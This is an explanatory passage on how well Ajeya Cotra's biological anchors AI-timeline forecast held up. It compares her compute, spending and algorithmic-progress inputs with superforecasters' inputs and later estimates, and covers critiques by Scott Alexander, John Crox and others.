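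*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares Cotra's inputs with those of about 30 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The table gives both as log rates. The last column uses estimates for chips, training costs and language model algorithms from Epoch AI and its collaborators.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Recent estimate |
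|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Spending on the largest training run | 0.28, from 2025 | 0.08, from 2024 | 0.88, since 2016 |
| Computation saved by better algorithms | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.43, for image recognition | 0.99 |

The spending row compares different periods. Cotra expected a jump to $1 billion by 2025 and slower growth afterwards, so the fast growth since 2016 doesn't contradict her forecast. The superforecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. In a discussion of his *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate of $400 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. That is well below Cotra's $1 billion but more than ten times the superforecasters' figure.

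Cotra slightly underestimated how fast hardware was improving and greatly underestimated how much computation a dollar bought at the start. By 2022 she thought that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. She had used an outdated chip and public rental prices, which are higher than what large companies pay, and had underestimated how much of a chip's peak speed developers could use. At the rate she had assumed, hardware would take about eight years to improve tenfold.

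The rate she got most wrong was the one for algorithms. She started from Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which gave a log rate of 0.52, and lowered it because researchers can directly optimise a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet train a transformative model and measure how much computation it needed. The rate for language models turned out to be about twice the one she started from and three to five times the one she used. She had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

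In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander blames this mistake for most of the error in Cotra's dates and traces the mistake to the easy target in Hernandez and Brown's study. He puts the growth in effective computation at 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the forecasts by Cotra and by Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023.

Alexander puts the distance to be covered at about 12 orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover that in 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would cover it in 12. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress, from 1.3-fold to threefold a year, gives 13 years. This simple calculation supports Alexander, although it assumes constant growth and Cotra expected spending growth to slow.

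Crox's results suggest that the growth rates were only about half the problem with Davidson's forecast. Davidson's model had full automation of the economy arriving around 2040. Crox reran it with updated growth rates for computation and algorithms, which moved the date to late 2034. He then assumed that AI systems from 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which lowered the effective computation needed for full automation about 5,000-fold. With both changes, the date became late 2028. His aggressive and conservative scenarios gave 2026 and 2035, and his overall average was 2030. The 2.5% is a judgement, and he acknowledges that it is hard to base on data.

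Other critics also blame the estimate of how much computation is needed. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that this was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* had earlier objected that her estimates spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, too wide a range to reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. Even at 10.7-fold a year, crossing that range takes 19 years, so a forecaster with exactly the right rates would still have been unsure of the date by about that long.

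Cotra gave yet another explanation in 2022, when she moved her median to 2040. Her most important reason was the lower bar of automating AI research. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten notes that none of her changes was simply faster algorithmic progress, even though a reader of her update had told her that newer data suggested a doubling every year.

Alexander says that a date of 2030 matches current opinion. This agreement doesn't confirm the date, because many of those opinions rely on the same recent trends and 2030 hasn't arrived.

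The superforecasters came closer to treating AI as an ordinary technology. Some argued that very high growth rates are hard to sustain and tend to return to the average, and many applied a modest multiplier to current costs. Hadshar found that their inputs would move the median date in Cotra's model from 2050 to about 2090. By 2023, a year or less after the superforecasters made their forecasts, chip prices and training costs had already changed faster than they had predicted. Their forecasts were more accurate than Cotra's only for algorithms, where they had assumed faster progress than she did.
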